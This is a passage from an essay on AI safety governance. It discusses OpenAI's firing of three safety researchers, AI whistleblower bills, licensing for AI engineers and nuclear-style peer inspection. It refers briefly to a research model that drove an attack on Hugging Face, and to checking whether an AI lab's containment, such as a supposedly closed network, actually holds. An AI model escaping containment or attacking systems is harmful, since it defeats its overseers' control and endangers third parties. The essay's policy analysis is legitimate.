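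The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says he was told he had breached trust by dealing with a third party through unapproved channels. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he also says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been urging developers to keep their models' reasoning readable, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss this with Greenblatt. Wang says the company dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she opened it by mistake, through access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier.

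In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). In a longer statement on 9 October, it described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' public letter had mentioned, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). A spokeswoman added that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings, and that the access to the email was not itself the problem.

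OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared or how it knows, so outsiders can't tell whether it fired them for a real leak or because they were inconvenient. A company needs to protect its designs, and dismissing people who leak them would not be retaliation. But other staff will decide whether to speak up based on what they can see. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account comes from one side of a dispute, but such fear is to be expected after three dismissals that the company has explained so vaguely.

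SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who told METR or Redwood about a danger, because neither is a permitted recipient. Balesni's internal proposals went to colleagues, a senior executive and a board member, so they might count as reports to superiors. A court would still have to decide whether a warning about less readable models described a "specific and substantial danger". The simplest improvement would be to add approved assessors to the list of recipients and bar companies from demanding to know who spoke to those assessors. Anthropic has taken a partial step by telling its staff to share information with METR, except for specified categories such as model architecture.

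Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports to regulators, Congress or a superior about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. That is broader than SB 53's catastrophic risk standard. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, go to court if the department took too long, and recover double back pay. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill faces the same January deadline as the other pending bills.

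The ban on waivers addresses a real problem. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it. Shares in an AI company can be worth far more than a salary, so double back pay may not adequately compensate an employee who loses them.

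There is good evidence that employees can expose misconduct and usually suffer for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, more than the financial regulator or the auditors did. But 82 per cent of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. In health care, where a whistleblower can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap suggests that money helps, although the industries also differ in other ways. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward.

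These protections still depend on someone noticing a problem and thinking it serious enough to risk a career. They would help the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring, but they do much less when a whole team has come to regard an odd alert as normal.

### Licences for AI engineers

Making AI engineering a profession might give engineers their own standard to hold the company to. In American medicine, a doctor who follows an employer's dangerous instruction can lose the licence she needs to work anywhere in the state. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes a similar system for engineers who build commercial AI products. They would need training and a licence, would have to follow the profession's technical and ethical standards, and could lose their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care. Sharma argues that this would move control over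 design from companies to engineers.

Unlike liability, the licensing proposal would give the engineer who sets up a test an immediate personal stake. She would also find it easier to tell a manager "My licence doesn't allow it" than "I'm worried". The people closest to the work, not officials, would write and update the standards.

Evidence from other occupations is not very encouraging for licensing. A White House review of the research, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* (2015), found that most studies did not show licensing improving quality or safety, though it cautioned that quality is hard to measure. Licensing also tends to raise wages and keep people out of the occupation. Medical examinations were introduced after centuries of practice, whereas AI developers have yet to agree on how to contain an agent. An examination for them today would mostly test methods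 that could be out of date within a year.

A company could also avoid the rule by organising its work differently. Many American states already let manufacturers employ engineers without a licence, and AI companies would surely ask for the same exemption. Without one, a company could have one licensed engineer sign for the work of fifty colleagues. A licence that covered only commercial products, as in Sharma's proposal, might not apply to a research model that nobody planned to release. Such a model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. Engineers also moved freely between laboratories and countries in 2026, so losing a licence would be a serious threat only if it were widely recognised.

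### How nuclear operators rate one another

Pressure can also come from other companies. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends about two weeks at a site. The team watches people work as well as reading their procedures, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

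The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant ratings from the public but announces them to the heads of all its member companies at a private meeting, so a chief executive whose plant does badly has to sit among colleagues who know it. The ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Inspection by peers influences everyday conduct much better than a statute can, because a shift supervisor from another plant can tell when a control room has become careless, and staff may admit things to a fellow operator that they would hide from an official.

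American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. But government regulation also became stricter after the accident, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. At Peach Bottom, years of criticism from INPO achieved little until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant. The chemical industry's experience suggests that peer pressure can fail without such a regulator behind it. Its Responsible Care programme at first had neither outside inspections nor penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the programme's members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it.

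AI developers share one of the conditions that made INPO possible. Nuclear operators feared that a single serious accident would turn the public against all of them. The attack on Hugging Face similarly brought investigations and lawsuits against companies that had no part in it. There are also few enough frontier developers for their chief executives to meet as a group, as six of them more or less did at the White House.

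But frontier developers in the United States don't need permission to operate, so no agency can withdraw it. Nuclear operators in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies that could pass costs on to their customers, and they gained little by keeping a safety improvement from one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and one can lose its lead through a delay of a few months. Nuclear operators also ran similar reactors and could agree on good practice, whereas AI has no settled standard. AI also has little compulsory insurance with premiums that would rise after a bad rating.

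Secrecy would be the most immediate obstacle to peer inspection. OpenAI dismissed three people over suspected leaks to a non-profit, so it seems unlikely to let Google's engineers spend two weeks on its premises. The Frontier Model Forum, which several developers founded in 2023, lets members exchange information about risks, but it does not inspect or rate its members. Peer inspectors could start with containment. They wouldn't need to know how a model works to check whether a supposedly closed network is open, or how long the person on duty takes to stop a run.
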